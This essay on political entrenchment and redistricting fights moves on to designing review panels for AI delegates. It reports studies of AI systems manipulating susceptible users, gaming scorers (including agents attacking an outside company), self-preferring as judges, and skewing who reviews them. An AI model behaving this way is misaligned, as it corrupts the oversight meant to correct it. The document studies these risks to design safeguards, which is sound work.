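In November 2018 Utah's voters narrowly approved Proposition 4, a citizens' initiative that created a seven-member redistricting commission. The legislature could reject the commission's maps and draw its own, but it had to publish its reasons within seven days. It also had to follow neutral standards and could not purposely or unduly favour a party or an incumbent. Any resident could sue, and a court that found a breach had to block the map.

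Initiatives in Utah can make only ordinary laws, which the legislature can normally repeal by a simple majority. In March 2020, before the new census figures arrived, the legislature replaced Proposition 4 with S.B. 200. The commission had been advisory from the start, according to the undisputed facts listed by Gibson (2025) in *League of Women Voters of Utah v. Utah State Legislature*, although Axios' *Judge orders Utah lawmakers to redraw congressional maps* (2025) describes the change as reducing it to that role. The more important loss was of the rules that bound the legislature itself: the ban on favouritism in its own maps, the duty to explain them and the residents' right to sue. In 2021 legislators passed a map that split Salt Lake County, where Democrats are strongest, among all four of the state's US House districts.

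In July 2024 all five justices of Utah's Supreme Court rejected the legislature's argument that it may amend or repeal an initiative like any other statute. Petersen (2024), in *League of Women Voters of Utah v. Utah State Legislature*, based the ruling on a clause in the state constitution that gives the people a right to "alter or reform their government". When voters use an initiative for that purpose, legislators may still change it in ways that leave the reform intact, but they must show that any change that impairs the reform is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

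Legislators then held an emergency session and proposed Amendment D, a constitutional amendment that would have restored their power over initiatives. The leaders of the two chambers wrote the ballot title themselves and told voters in it that the amendment would "strengthen the initiative process" (Utah Supreme Court, 2024). The court voided the amendment because the ballot wording was misleading and because the legislature had not published the amendment's text in newspapers, which the constitution required.

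In August 2025 Judge Dianna Gibson applied the new test and found that S.B. 200 failed it. She imposed a new map that November, and a Democrat won the new Salt Lake seat a year later. By the time the court enforced Proposition 4, Utah had held two House elections on the legislature's map.

The delay arose partly because the question was new. Justice Diana Hagen wrote in an opinion quoted by News From The States that only seven initiatives had passed in 124 years, and that no legislature before 2018 had immediately undone one. The protection came from judges rather than from the initiative's text, so later judges could narrow it. That is one reason SB 134, which added two seats to the same court, worried the initiative's supporters.

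Republicans next tried to repeal Proposition 4 through their own initiative. They needed signatures from 8% of registered voters statewide and in at least 26 of the 29 state Senate districts, and in early March 2026 they had enough in exactly 26 districts. Better Boundaries, the group behind Proposition 4, was mailing signers forms to withdraw their names, with stamped return envelopes. Legislators responded by changing the rules during the count. They passed a law, effective immediately, that barred clerks from accepting withdrawals in prepaid envelopes, according to KUER's *Salt Lake County district signature removals* (2026). The petition still failed, with enough signatures in only 24 districts, according to KPCW's *Effort to repeal Utah anti-gerrymandering law officially fails, lieutenant governor says* (2026).

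In November 2026 Utah voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have required 60% support for initiatives that raise taxes. But another amendment, on publishing ballot measures, was ahead with about 60% in early results, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah voters oppose Amendment B, while Amendment A appears to pass*. It would remove the newspaper requirement that had helped to defeat Amendment D. The legislature had approved it unanimously, and the case for it was reasonable, since few people read printed notices and the state could save up to $1.4 million every two years. Still, it would take a safeguard out of the constitution and let legislators decide by ordinary law how to notify the public.

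### California: voters set aside their own commission's map

California's redistricting commission has stronger protection because its rules are in the state constitution, which legislators cannot amend without the voters. In August 2025, in response to redistricting in Texas, the Democratic-led legislature drew a new US House map and asked voters to use it instead of the commission's map for the 2026, 2028 and 2030 elections. Voters approved the measure, Proposition 50, by 64.4% to 35.6% that November, according to Brookings' *Will Virginia be the final mid-decade redistricting battle?* (2026). The commission is still due to draw the next map after the 2030 census.

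The politicians who gained from Proposition 50 could not pass it alone. They had to persuade the voters, who had created the commission and could see the actual map before voting. If the commission was meant to stop legislators from drawing districts without voters' permission, its protection worked.

If the purpose was to stop any party from drawing districts for its own benefit, the protection failed. Most Californian voters favour Democrats, so a statewide majority was deciding whether to reduce a minority's representation. Even voters who are outsiders to a dispute between politicians can favour one of the parties. Supporters answer that Texas had left them little choice, and that giving up seats on principle would have rewarded the state that broke the custom first. That is a serious argument, but any state can make it once another has broken the custom.

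### Virginia: four days before the election

Virginia's voters put a bipartisan redistricting commission into the state constitution in 2020. When it deadlocked the next year, the state's Supreme Court drew the maps. Five years later, the legislature's Democratic majority wanted to suspend the arrangement and use a map expected to give Democrats 10 of the state's 11 U.S. House seats instead of six.

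Virginia's legislature must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election for the lower house in between, and voters must then approve it in a referendum. That election lets voters remove legislators who support an amendment they dislike. Democrats held the first vote on 31 October 2025, four days before election day. Early voting had begun on 19 September, and about 1.3 million people, or 40% of the eventual total, had already voted.

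The second vote followed in early 2026. A trial judge ruled against the amendment in January, but the Supreme Court let the referendum go ahead while it considered the case (Levitt 2026, *McDougle v. Nardo*). On 21 April voters approved the amendment with 51.7% of the vote (1,604,276 to 1,499,393). On 8 May the court voided the result by four votes to three.

Kelsey (2026), in *Scott v. McDougle*, wrote for the majority that an election is the whole period in which people vote, not just the last day. On the state's reading, legislators could have held their first vote on a proposal a day before the polls closed. Among 63 amendments since 1971, the majority found no earlier case in which the legislature had first approved a proposal after voting had begun. Andrews and Boleman (2026), in *Virginia Supreme Court overturns redistricting referendum vote in 4-3 ruling*, report that Chief Justice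 Cleo Powell dissented over the definition of an election.

The majority's reading suits the purpose of the rule better, because people who have already voted cannot use their vote to object. But the remedy was severe, because more than three million people had voted on the amendment. Democrats had also kept the lower house in November, so a timely first vote might well have led to the same result. The ruling also protected a map the court had drawn. On the other hand, the state had insisted that judges wait until after the referendum. If a popular vote then excused every earlier breach, no court could ever enforce the procedure.

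### Missouri: an official who controlled the timing

Missouri's constitution lets voters petition for a referendum on "any act" of the legislature. After Republicans passed a new House map in September 2025, opponents submitted more than 300,000 signatures that December. Previous officials had suspended a law once signatures were submitted, but Secretary of State Denny Hoskins, a Republican, treated the map as in force while he checked the petition. In May 2026 the state's Supreme Court ruled that he could, because under the constitution filing signatures does not immediately suspend a law (KBIA's *In blow to Democrats, Missouri Supreme Court says map that targets Rep* (2026)).

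Hoskins waited until the day of the August primary to reject the petition (Los Angeles Times, *Missouri high court blocks Trump-backed congressional map*, 2026). In September the Missouri Supreme Court unanimously overruled him and held that the new map had never become law (KCUR, *Missouri Supreme Court puts referendum to overturn new congressional map on ballot*, 2026). Voters rejected the map in November by 62% to 38%. Legislators may draw another map before 2028, though opponents could petition again (KBIA, *Missourians reject Trump-backed congressional map by defeating Proposition A*, 2026).

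| State | Attempted change | Consent required | Could those who gained act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Replace Proposition 4 | Legislature and governor | Yes, until the ruling of 2024 |
| California | Set aside the commission's House map | Two-thirds of each chamber, then voters | No |
| Virginia | Suspend the commission's role | Two legislative votes with an election between them, then voters | No |
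| Missouri | Replace the existing House map | Legislature and governor, plus voters if enough people petition | Yes, unless a petition succeeds |

Even when voters made the final decision, the people who stood to gain often controlled the wording of the question. When Virginians voted on suspending a redistricting commission, the ballot question was whether to "restore fairness" in the coming elections, which sounds much more appealing. Someone with no stake in the outcome should write the question and set the date.

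### Voting rules that would survive a vote on themselves

In 2004 the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson asked which voting rules a group would keep if it could vote on them. In their model, a group repeatedly decides whether to keep things as they are or make a change. The less often members expect to want change, the more votes they want a change to require. A rule is self-stable if no alternative could win enough votes, under that same rule, to replace it.

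Suppose that a nine-member panel can end an incumbent's authority with five votes. Five members would rather require six, and the other four are content with the current rule. If the same threshold applies to changing the rule, the five can raise it to six. Returning to five would then take six votes, and only four members want to. The five-vote rule is therefore not self-stable, while the six-vote rule is. The change helps the incumbent, who now needs four supporters on the panel instead of five.

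The panel can prevent this by using separate thresholds, which Barberà and Jackson also studied. If ending the incumbent's authority takes five votes but changing the rules takes six, the five members cannot raise the threshold. This supports the common practice of making it harder to change rules than to make ordinary decisions.

Self-stability shows only whether a rule is likely to last, and a bad rule can be very stable. It also depends on who is on the panel, so an incumbent who can appoint members can make a stable rule unstable. A majority may also get around the higher threshold by reinterpreting the rules, so who interprets the amendment rule can matter as much as the threshold itself. The US Senate formally needs two-thirds of the senators voting to end debate on a change to its rules. In 2013 a simple majority instead reinterpreted the existing rules, which lowered the number of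 votes needed to end debate on most nominations from 60 to a majority.

### Rules that take effect later

Adrian Vermeule, an American law professor, argued in 2001 that some constitutional rules work by keeping decision-makers uncertain about whom a decision will help. Delay is one way to create that uncertainty. His examples include the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, which delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election, so a member who votes for a raise might no longer be in office when it takes effect.

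Suppose that a government can pass a law giving whichever party is in power five more seats on an electoral commission than its opponents. If *p* is the chance that the government will still be in power when the law takes effect, its expected advantage is

5*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 5(2*p* − 1)

If the law takes effect at once, *p* is 1 and the government expects to gain all five seats. If the government has a 50% chance of losing power before the law takes effect, its expected advantage is zero. With a 90% chance of staying in power, it still expects an advantage of four seats. Delay therefore restrains a government most when it could lose power, and a dominant party like Bukele's has little reason to worry about it.

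Delay also fails when the rule favours a particular group rather than whoever is in office. Splitting Salt Lake County among four districts would help Republicans in almost any year, so even with a delay, the people who drew the map would have known whom it helped. Hungary's electoral formula, by contrast, favoured the largest party, which in 2026 was Fidesz's opponent.

The 27th Amendment creates less uncertainty than it seems to about who will receive a pay rise, since more than nine in ten House members who seek re-election usually win. It is probably more useful for letting voters punish a pay rise before anyone receives it. Virginia's intervening election has the same purpose, and the dispute there shows how precisely a drafter must define the delay. A rule that required the legislature's first vote at least six months before voting began would have prevented most of that dispute.

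### Harder rules for the most important protections

Making every rule hard to change would also block routine repairs. In 2018 the constitutional lawyers Rosalind Dixon and David Landau examined tiered amendment rules, which reserve the highest thresholds for a few provisions. In South Africa, for example, most constitutional amendments need two-thirds of the National Assembly, but a change to the founding values in section 1 needs three-quarters and the support of six of the nine provinces in the second chamber. The African National Congress won about 70% of the Assembly's seats in 2004, enough for the lower threshold but not the higher one.

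The clause that sets the three-quarters requirement can itself be changed only by a three-quarters vote. Otherwise, a party with two-thirds of the seats could first lower the requirement and then change the founding values, much as El Salvador's Assembly changed its amendment procedure before the term limits. El Salvador's "eternity clause" was supposed to be beyond amendment, but it gave little protection once the governing party had chosen the judges who would have to enforce it.

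Under a rule Missouri adopted in November 2026, legislators need 80% of both chambers to propose a change to a successful citizens' initiative, and voters must then approve it, according to KCUR's *Missouri voters gave 2 big wins to direct democracy* (2026). Seven of the state's 34 senators can therefore block a proposal. The rule responds to a real weakness. In 2018 Missourians voted to have a non-partisan demographer draw their state legislative districts, and in 2020 legislators persuaded them to repeal that reform before anyone had used it (Associated Press' *Missouri voters dump never-used redistricting reforms* (2020)). But the new rule, which 60% of voters approved, also makes it very hard for legislators to correct a badly drafted initiative. It covers initiatives passed since 2010, and that provision may face a challenge in court.

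People who focus on a high threshold can also overlook other ways to make a decision last. Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs argued in 2015 that politicians entrench themselves by changing who has political power as well as by writing rules that are hard to amend. For example, Congress could repeal Social Security, the US public pension system, by an ordinary majority, but tens of millions of recipients would vote against anyone who tried. An incumbent who can build a large enough group of dependants may therefore not need rules that are hard to amend. A party can also entrench itself by changing who may vote or by redrawing districts, and an incumbent who can influence elections this way may eventually meet any threshold.

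### When the protected body is already captured

A strict amendment rule protects a captured body just as well as a sound one. This problem is more serious for rules than for individual appointments, because members eventually leave while a rule can last indefinitely. New governments in Poland and Hungary both wanted to repair what their predecessors had done, but they had very different powers to do so.

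In Poland, the Law and Justice party, which governed from 2015 to 2023, filled contested seats on the Constitutional Tribunal and let parliament choose most of the council that nominates judges. In October 2023 a coalition led by Donald Tusk won 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house. This gave it a majority, but not the three-fifths needed to override a presidential veto, which is 276 votes if everyone attends. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, stayed in office until August 2025, and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, also had Law and Justice's support.

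Tusk's ministers could change what they controlled directly. They replaced the managers of public broadcasting and the national prosecutor within a few months, and the European Union released funds it had withheld over the rule of law. But when parliament passed laws in 2024 to reform the judicial council and the Constitutional Tribunal, Duda sent them to the Tribunal for review, so the captured Tribunal was asked to rule on its own reform.

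The ministers' shortcuts also set a precedent. To replace the national prosecutor, for instance, the justice minister declared that the prosecutor's return from retirement in 2022 had been legally invalid. He may have been right, but the next government can use the same method against his appointees. The courts are even harder to fix, because the disputed council had nominated well over 2,000 judges, who had decided a very large number of cases. In October 2024 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, warned against treating all those appointments as void without any individual assessment.

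Hungary's new governing party, Tisza, holds two-thirds of the seats in parliament, so it can amend the constitution without anyone else's agreement. Since 2013, the Constitutional Court has been able to review amendments only for procedural faults. Tisza could legally change the court's size, its judges' terms and the way parliament elects them. Fidesz had kept the amendment threshold low enough for one party to meet alone, which helped it capture the country's institutions and now makes them easier to repair.

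European law is the main outside limit on changing these rules. Hungary ended the term of its Supreme Court president, András Baka, three and a half years early in 2012, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016 that this had violated his rights. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled against Hungary in 2014 for ending its data protection supervisor's term early. A government that dismissed Fidesz's appointees in the same way could lose similar cases. Neither ruling put the dismissed official back in the job, so European courts are better at imposing consequences for a removal than at preventing one.

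### Leaving room for repair

The most common replies to this objection are delay, expiry and outside consent, and each reduces the problem at some cost.

Delaying reforms lets a captured body keep working in the meantime, as happens when court seats open only after the next review. If Poland's reforms could start only after the next election, a returning Law and Justice government could also repeal them before they took effect.

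A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. If a protection has a sunset clause, an incumbent can end it by refusing to renew it. A sunset clause that applies only to changes to the protection restores the original rule unless the required people approve the change again. Proposition 50 has roughly this form, because the power to draw maps returns to the commission after 2030. But the time limit may have made voters more willing to accept the change, and a party could ask for another "temporary" exception before the first one ends.

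Requiring an outside body's consent is probably the strongest safeguard, because that body can stop a harmful change and approve a genuine repair without years of delay. It must gain nothing from the result and owe nothing to the incumbent. Venezuela's tribunal was formally separate from the legislature, but it still served the government when it filled seats on the electoral council. California's voters were independent of their legislators but shared a party with most of them.

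An outside body also needs a narrow question to decide. As with packed courts, the easiest is whether anyone changed the membership in breach of the rules then in force. If so, the outside body could restore the earlier arrangement. This test would catch an incumbent who replaced a panel's members unlawfully, but not one who captured the panel through lawful appointments, as Fidesz largely did in Hungary. The appointment rules therefore still have to be sound before anyone locks them in.

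## How an AI delegate could affect who reviews it

The officeholders in the earlier cases changed their reviewers mostly through laws, appointments and dismissals, which left a public record. An AI delegate could affect who sits on its review panel in three ways, and two of them may leave no such record:

- Formal powers: people may have authorised the delegate to make appointments, spend a budget or set schedules.
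- Work product: the delegate may draft eligibility criteria, check applicants' backgrounds, rank them for a shortlist or write the software for a draw, while people make the final decision.
- Beneficiaries: people who gain from the delegate's renewal may change the panel for it.

### Comparison with a human incumbent

Constitutions often give human incumbents powers over their reviewers, and removing those powers may take an amendment. An AI delegate has only the powers people give it, so this should be the easiest of the three routes to close. The main risk is that someone grants a power by accident, because software permissions tend to come in bundles. A delegate with an ordinary administrator's account may be able to leave a vacancy unadvertised, hold up an expert's fee or move a hearing, even though it can't add seats to a panel or dismiss a member. It could also cut off a reviewer's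 access to records, as US agencies did to the inspectors general in January 2025.

Human incumbents' staff also prepare shortlists and check candidates, but they can object, resign or talk to a journalist, and their differing biases partly cancel out. A single AI system applies the same bias to every application. If an AI delegate did the screening that California leaves to three auditors, a slight preference could affect every place on its review panel without any single decision looking wrong. People would still make the final choice, but only from the names the system had kept.

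Human incumbents also have beneficiaries who act for them. Deputies from Nayib Bukele's party and its allies voted to dismiss El Salvador's judges. Voters can identify a party and punish it, but the companies and officials who benefit from an AI delegate's renewal are harder to hold to account because few of them face election. They can change the review panel even if the delegate behaves perfectly, so testing the delegate will not reveal the problem.

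### Selection without intent

A delegate can change who reviews it even if nobody designed it to and it has no goal of keeping its authority. Suppose 1,000 users are eligible to vote on renewing a delegate, and 480 are satisfied with it while 520 are not. If 120 of the dissatisfied users stop using the service before the vote and so don't take part, the delegate wins by 480 to 400, although nobody has changed their mind.

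Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, gave this kind of effect its name. It happens when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it receives, including the mix of people who supply the data. For example, if a news service scores its recommender on how well it predicts clicks, the score rises when the recommender predicts better, but also when unpredictable readers leave. One way to discourage the recommender from driving readers away is to train it only on immediate rewards, so that it does not learn from the later benefits of their leaving.

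In one test of that precaution, an agent repeatedly chose between two actions called "defect" and "cooperate". Defecting raised its current reward by half a point but lowered its next reward by one point. An agent that learns only from the current reward should always defect, and under ordinary training the agents almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents now often cooperated, giving up immediate reward for more later. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but copies that happened to keep cooperating scored higher, so the selection step preserved them.

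The researchers ran a simulated news service 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without. The training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader. The extra shift appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that better systems may be more prone to it. Because the researchers built the possibility of such shifts into the simulation, the results show that selection can amplify them but not how common they are in real services.

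They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from changes it had caused. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

A company that ran its delegate in 50 cities and kept the versions that won renewal most often would be doing something similar to population-based training. If some versions won because dissatisfied people had dropped out of the electorate, the company would copy those versions without knowing why they did well. Human politicians go through selection too, but a party cannot copy its most successful mayor for use in other cities.

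Later experiments found related effects in language models. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models to maximise approval from simulated users, and the models learned to give manipulative replies. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and behave normally with the rest. A test that averages over all reviewers could easily miss this. According to an August 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, agents that had attacked an outside company during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked.

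### AI screening of applicants

Shortlisting is probably the most likely job for an AI system in choosing a panel, and good evidence from hiring shows how it can go wrong. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before chatbots were common and had several language models each write a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. The researchers asked for summaries of ordinary length and randomised the order in each pair.

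When the researchers statistically controlled for writing quality, the larger models chose their own summaries 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the human ones. A gap of 82 points means that a model picked its own summary about 91 times out of 100. The researchers also compared three models with human raters, and these models tended to choose their own summaries even where the raters thought the human ones were better.

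The preference was much weaker when both summaries came from AI models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 to 15.5 points, while GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's over its own. None of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers used the human ratings as the standard. Much of the bias may therefore be a preference for machine-written prose in general.

The researchers also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, selecting four of ten résumés for interviews. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries.

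If an AI delegate screened applicants to its own panel, it could favour its regular users in this way without any information about their opinions. Suppose that a fifth of the applicants support the delegate, and that 80% of these supporters write their applications with its help, compared with 30% of the other applicants. If the delegate shortlists assisted applications 60% more often, supporters go from 20% of the applicants to about 24% of the shortlist. If nine panel members are then drawn fairly from a large shortlist, the chance that most of them are supporters rises from 2% to 4%. A second round of the same screening raises it to about 7%.

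### AI judges and their own answers

Some panels may also use AI systems to assess the delegate's work or to vote. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models could often recognise their own writing, and that models better at recognising it also favoured it more.

Newer models still show the bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors and eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. The main measure holds the answer fixed and changes only the judge:

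bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is two places. The average bias was 1.22 places out of a possible seven, and all eight models ranked their own answers higher, on average, than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32.

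Counting how often a model picks its own answer would have been a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but the other judges also rated Claude's answers highly, so its bias was only 0.97 places. The smaller Qwen model ranked most competitors' answers above its own, but it still placed its own higher than the other judges did.

Anonymity gave little protection. The bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions, when the researchers revealed who had written each answer. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference.

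These results do not show which judges were right, because the doctors have not finished reviewing the answers. A model probably writes and judges by similar standards, so a model with unusually good standards would also rank its own answers higher than the other judges do. But a designer without an independent measure of quality cannot tell good judgment from favouritism, so they should not let a delegate's own model judge its work.

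### Related models

Using a different model from the same developer may not solve the problem. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of openly available models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. No model judged its own answers, but models did judge answers from others in their family. They collected 9,312 judgments on pairs of answers to 194 prompts, showing each pair in both orders.

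Every model family received more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. For example, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other judges gave them an average of 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others gave them 42.1%, so the bias was about 7.6 points in both cases.

An auditor who checked only whether each judge preferred its own family would have found a very different result, with a bias of 16 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi. That check confuses favouritism with quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. An auditor of a review panel could make the same mistake, accusing a good delegate's allies of bias and missing a bad delegate's allies.

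Familiarity may partly explain the family effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured effect by 61%, though that does not prove that familiarity caused the effect.

A reviewer from another company may also be related to the delegate through its training. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write 30,000 training examples. They trained separate copies of smaller "student" models on each set, then had the three original models judge the students' answers. Their score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the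 score is 20%, because 60 is 20% more than 50.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the student's training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, different version | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These scores come from comparing GPT-4o's family with Gemini's. The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so it does not occur in every pair of models. Where it does occur, it grows with the share of training data from the related model, and the researchers found no clear threshold below which it disappears.

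The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students. Their accuracy ranged from about 30% to 53%, where guessing would score about 50%. But a small classifier the researchers trained for this identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried traces of their origin. Asking an AI reviewer to declare a conflict of interest would therefore be of little use. A designer would need the reviewer's training history, which most developers don't disclose.

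Not every study finds that AI judges favour models from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, checked whether its AI judges were more lenient towards their own model families and found no strong pattern. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied models that work with images as well as text, found self-preference in every model it tested. It also found signs of favouritism among models based on Qwen, where nine of 12 comparisons between different models were positive. The task may explain some of the difference between studies. Li and colleagues found less bias on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, than on writing. Judging whether an AI delegate has served people well is more like judging writing.

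### Why this is a composition problem

An AI assistant can change the balance of a review panel while its members stay the same. Suppose that nine members vote by majority on whether to renew a delegate, and that each has a 20% chance of wrongly favouring it. If their errors are independent, the chance that five or more make this mistake is about 2%. Now suppose that five of them follow one AI assistant's summary, which also has a 20% chance of wrongly favouring the delegate. Each member is as reliable as before, but the summary now determines five votes, which is a majority, so the chance of a wrong renewal rises to 20%.

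If the model is related to the delegate, its errors are also more likely to favour renewal. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, a panel with one judge from the same family as one of the candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Favouritism doesn't explain all of these differences, because the judges were also unstable, changing 55.4% of their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. The models were fairly old and small. But the study supports taking the choice of AI judges as seriously as the choice of human ones, and the researchers acknowledge that someone could use such results to build a panel that favours a particular family.

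Mixing models reduces bias, though perhaps less than it seems. When Xu and colleagues combined each large model with two small ones and took a majority vote, GPT-4o's preference for its own summaries over human ones fell from 82 points to 30. But replacing the small models with two coin flips would also have halved the bias, to 41 points. A mixed panel can therefore look fairer partly because some of its members do not judge very well.

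Telling a model to be impartial gives inconsistent results. In the hiring study, an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the summary reduced Llama's bias from 79 points to 30 but DeepSeek's only from 72 to 60. Li and colleagues found that instructions did not help with bias towards related models, perhaps because the judges could not recognise the related text. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples worked better, reducing the gap between errors for and against the related model from 17.8 points to 7.3.

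A panel that refuses all AI help may be unable to check a delegate that makes thousands of decisions a day. If the panel uses AI, the rules on membership should also cover those systems, including who chooses them and what relation each may have to the delegate.

### Who chooses AI reviewers today

Current arrangements for outside review of AI show how much say developers have over their own reviewers. These arrangements concern companies and their models, and were not written for AI delegates whose authority comes up for renewal.

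Developers usually decide which outside evaluators may test a model before release, what those evaluators may see and how long they have. Developers do not choose the staff of public evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but these bodies still depend largely on developers' consent for access.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators should learn more than visitors do, but a company that hosts them voluntarily can presumably choose them and end the arrangement.

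Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord with the White House that includes an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. If each company hires its own auditor, that auditor will have some of the same reasons to be lenient as the pollution auditors that factories in Gujarat chose and paid. The board committee might help if its members are independent of management. US law already requires a committee of independent directors to hire a listed company's financial auditor.

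Illinois legislators have also taken up the subject in SB 315, which deals with independent audits of large AI developers. The wording on who hires the auditor matters a great deal in any such law, because a company that must get an audit will normally choose the auditor unless the law gives that job to someone else.

Two California bills focus on who may review AI. The 2025 text of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. AB 1405, as drafted that year, would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Both could exclude unsuitable reviewers, but developers that can still choose among approved reviewers may favour lenient ones.

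### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

When Albania's government announced Diella, Prime Minister Edi Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, and the government gave no details of human oversight. Diella's actual powers are much smaller, because final decisions stay with people, as Rama also said. It has no known formal power over its reviewers.

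An AI delegate has beneficiaries. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that Albania's National Agency for Information Society developed Diella, the country's AI minister, with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. An investigation into alleged tender rigging at the agency was still under way when Diella completed its first year, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). In *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, the journalist Sula (2026) goes further and accuses Diella of being a smokescreen for a plan to misappropriate funds, but the investigation alone does not prove this.

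Diella's mandate has no fixed term, so it continues until someone ends it. The decree behind the appointment made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he could probably end the mandate most easily. Parliament could also remove his government.

Besides the opposition's failed case in the Constitutional Court, Diella has led to a lawsuit by Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice the government used for it. Newsit.gr's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* reports that she had agreed to appear as a virtual assistant on the government's services website, under a contract that expired on 31 December 2025. She says she never agreed to a ministerial role and is seeking €1 million in damages. The government calls the lawsuit absurd. In March, Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reported that a Tirana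 court had refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case proceed. Even if Bisha wins, the government could probably give Diella another face.

Diella therefore remains in place, though Rama now describes it more modestly. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). The government never set up a body to review Diella, so scrutiny has come mainly from opposition politicians, journalists, prosecutors and an actress.

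## A worked design for an AI delegate's review panel

The design below is for an invented case. A city spends about $500 million a year on goods and services, and it gives an AI system authority for three years to write tenders, score bids and award contracts. A private company, the operator, built the system and runs it for a fee. Every three years, nine residents decide whether to renew the system's authority. If they don't, it lapses and city staff take over the purchasing.

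Published proposals already include recurring review of this kind. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on AI in city planning, sorts municipal systems into four tiers. The third tier includes systems that materially influence how a city allocates resources, as this one would. These systems must be checked throughout their working life, be ready for an independent audit and give residents an enforceable way to seek a remedy. A city that adopts such a scheme still has to decide who reviews the systems.

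### The pool and the draw

The county court picks 10,000 adults at random from its jury list and invites them to serve. Those who accept form the pool. The city chose residents because they pay for what it buys, and because neither the system nor its operator can easily add or remove them. It rejected a pool of suppliers and procurement staff, although they know more about purchasing, because suppliers that lost contracts would tend to drop out.

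Some people in the pool will have ties to the operator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors of AI companies disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between industry and auditing. The city borrows both ideas. Nobody who has worked for the operator or taken its money in the past five years may serve, and members may not take a job there for three years after they leave the panel. Looser ties, such as a job at a firm that sells to the city through the system, go into a public register but do not disqualify anyone, because banning them could remove a large part of the pool, including many people who have seen the system at work.

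People can decline the invitation, so the city considered quotas for age and income. But *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that when volunteers differ from the panel the organisers want, no method can give every volunteer exactly the same chance of selection. Quotas are also a problem because the city refills one seat a year. A quota might leave only a few dozen people eligible for the next vacancy, and the operator could work out who they are.

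The state auditor runs the draw with the repeatable public-lottery method Eastlake described. The IETF's *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (2023), a draft update of that method, notes that people have already used such techniques for other selections. The rejected alternative is a draw by the city's own software. Lalev's *Distributed Random Number Generation for the Needs of Public Governance* (2018) observes that computerised selection always raises questions about transparency, and gives Bulgaria's courts as an example.

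The auditor draws the first nine members before the city chooses an operator, when no company yet has a reason to befriend them.

### Nine seats and six votes

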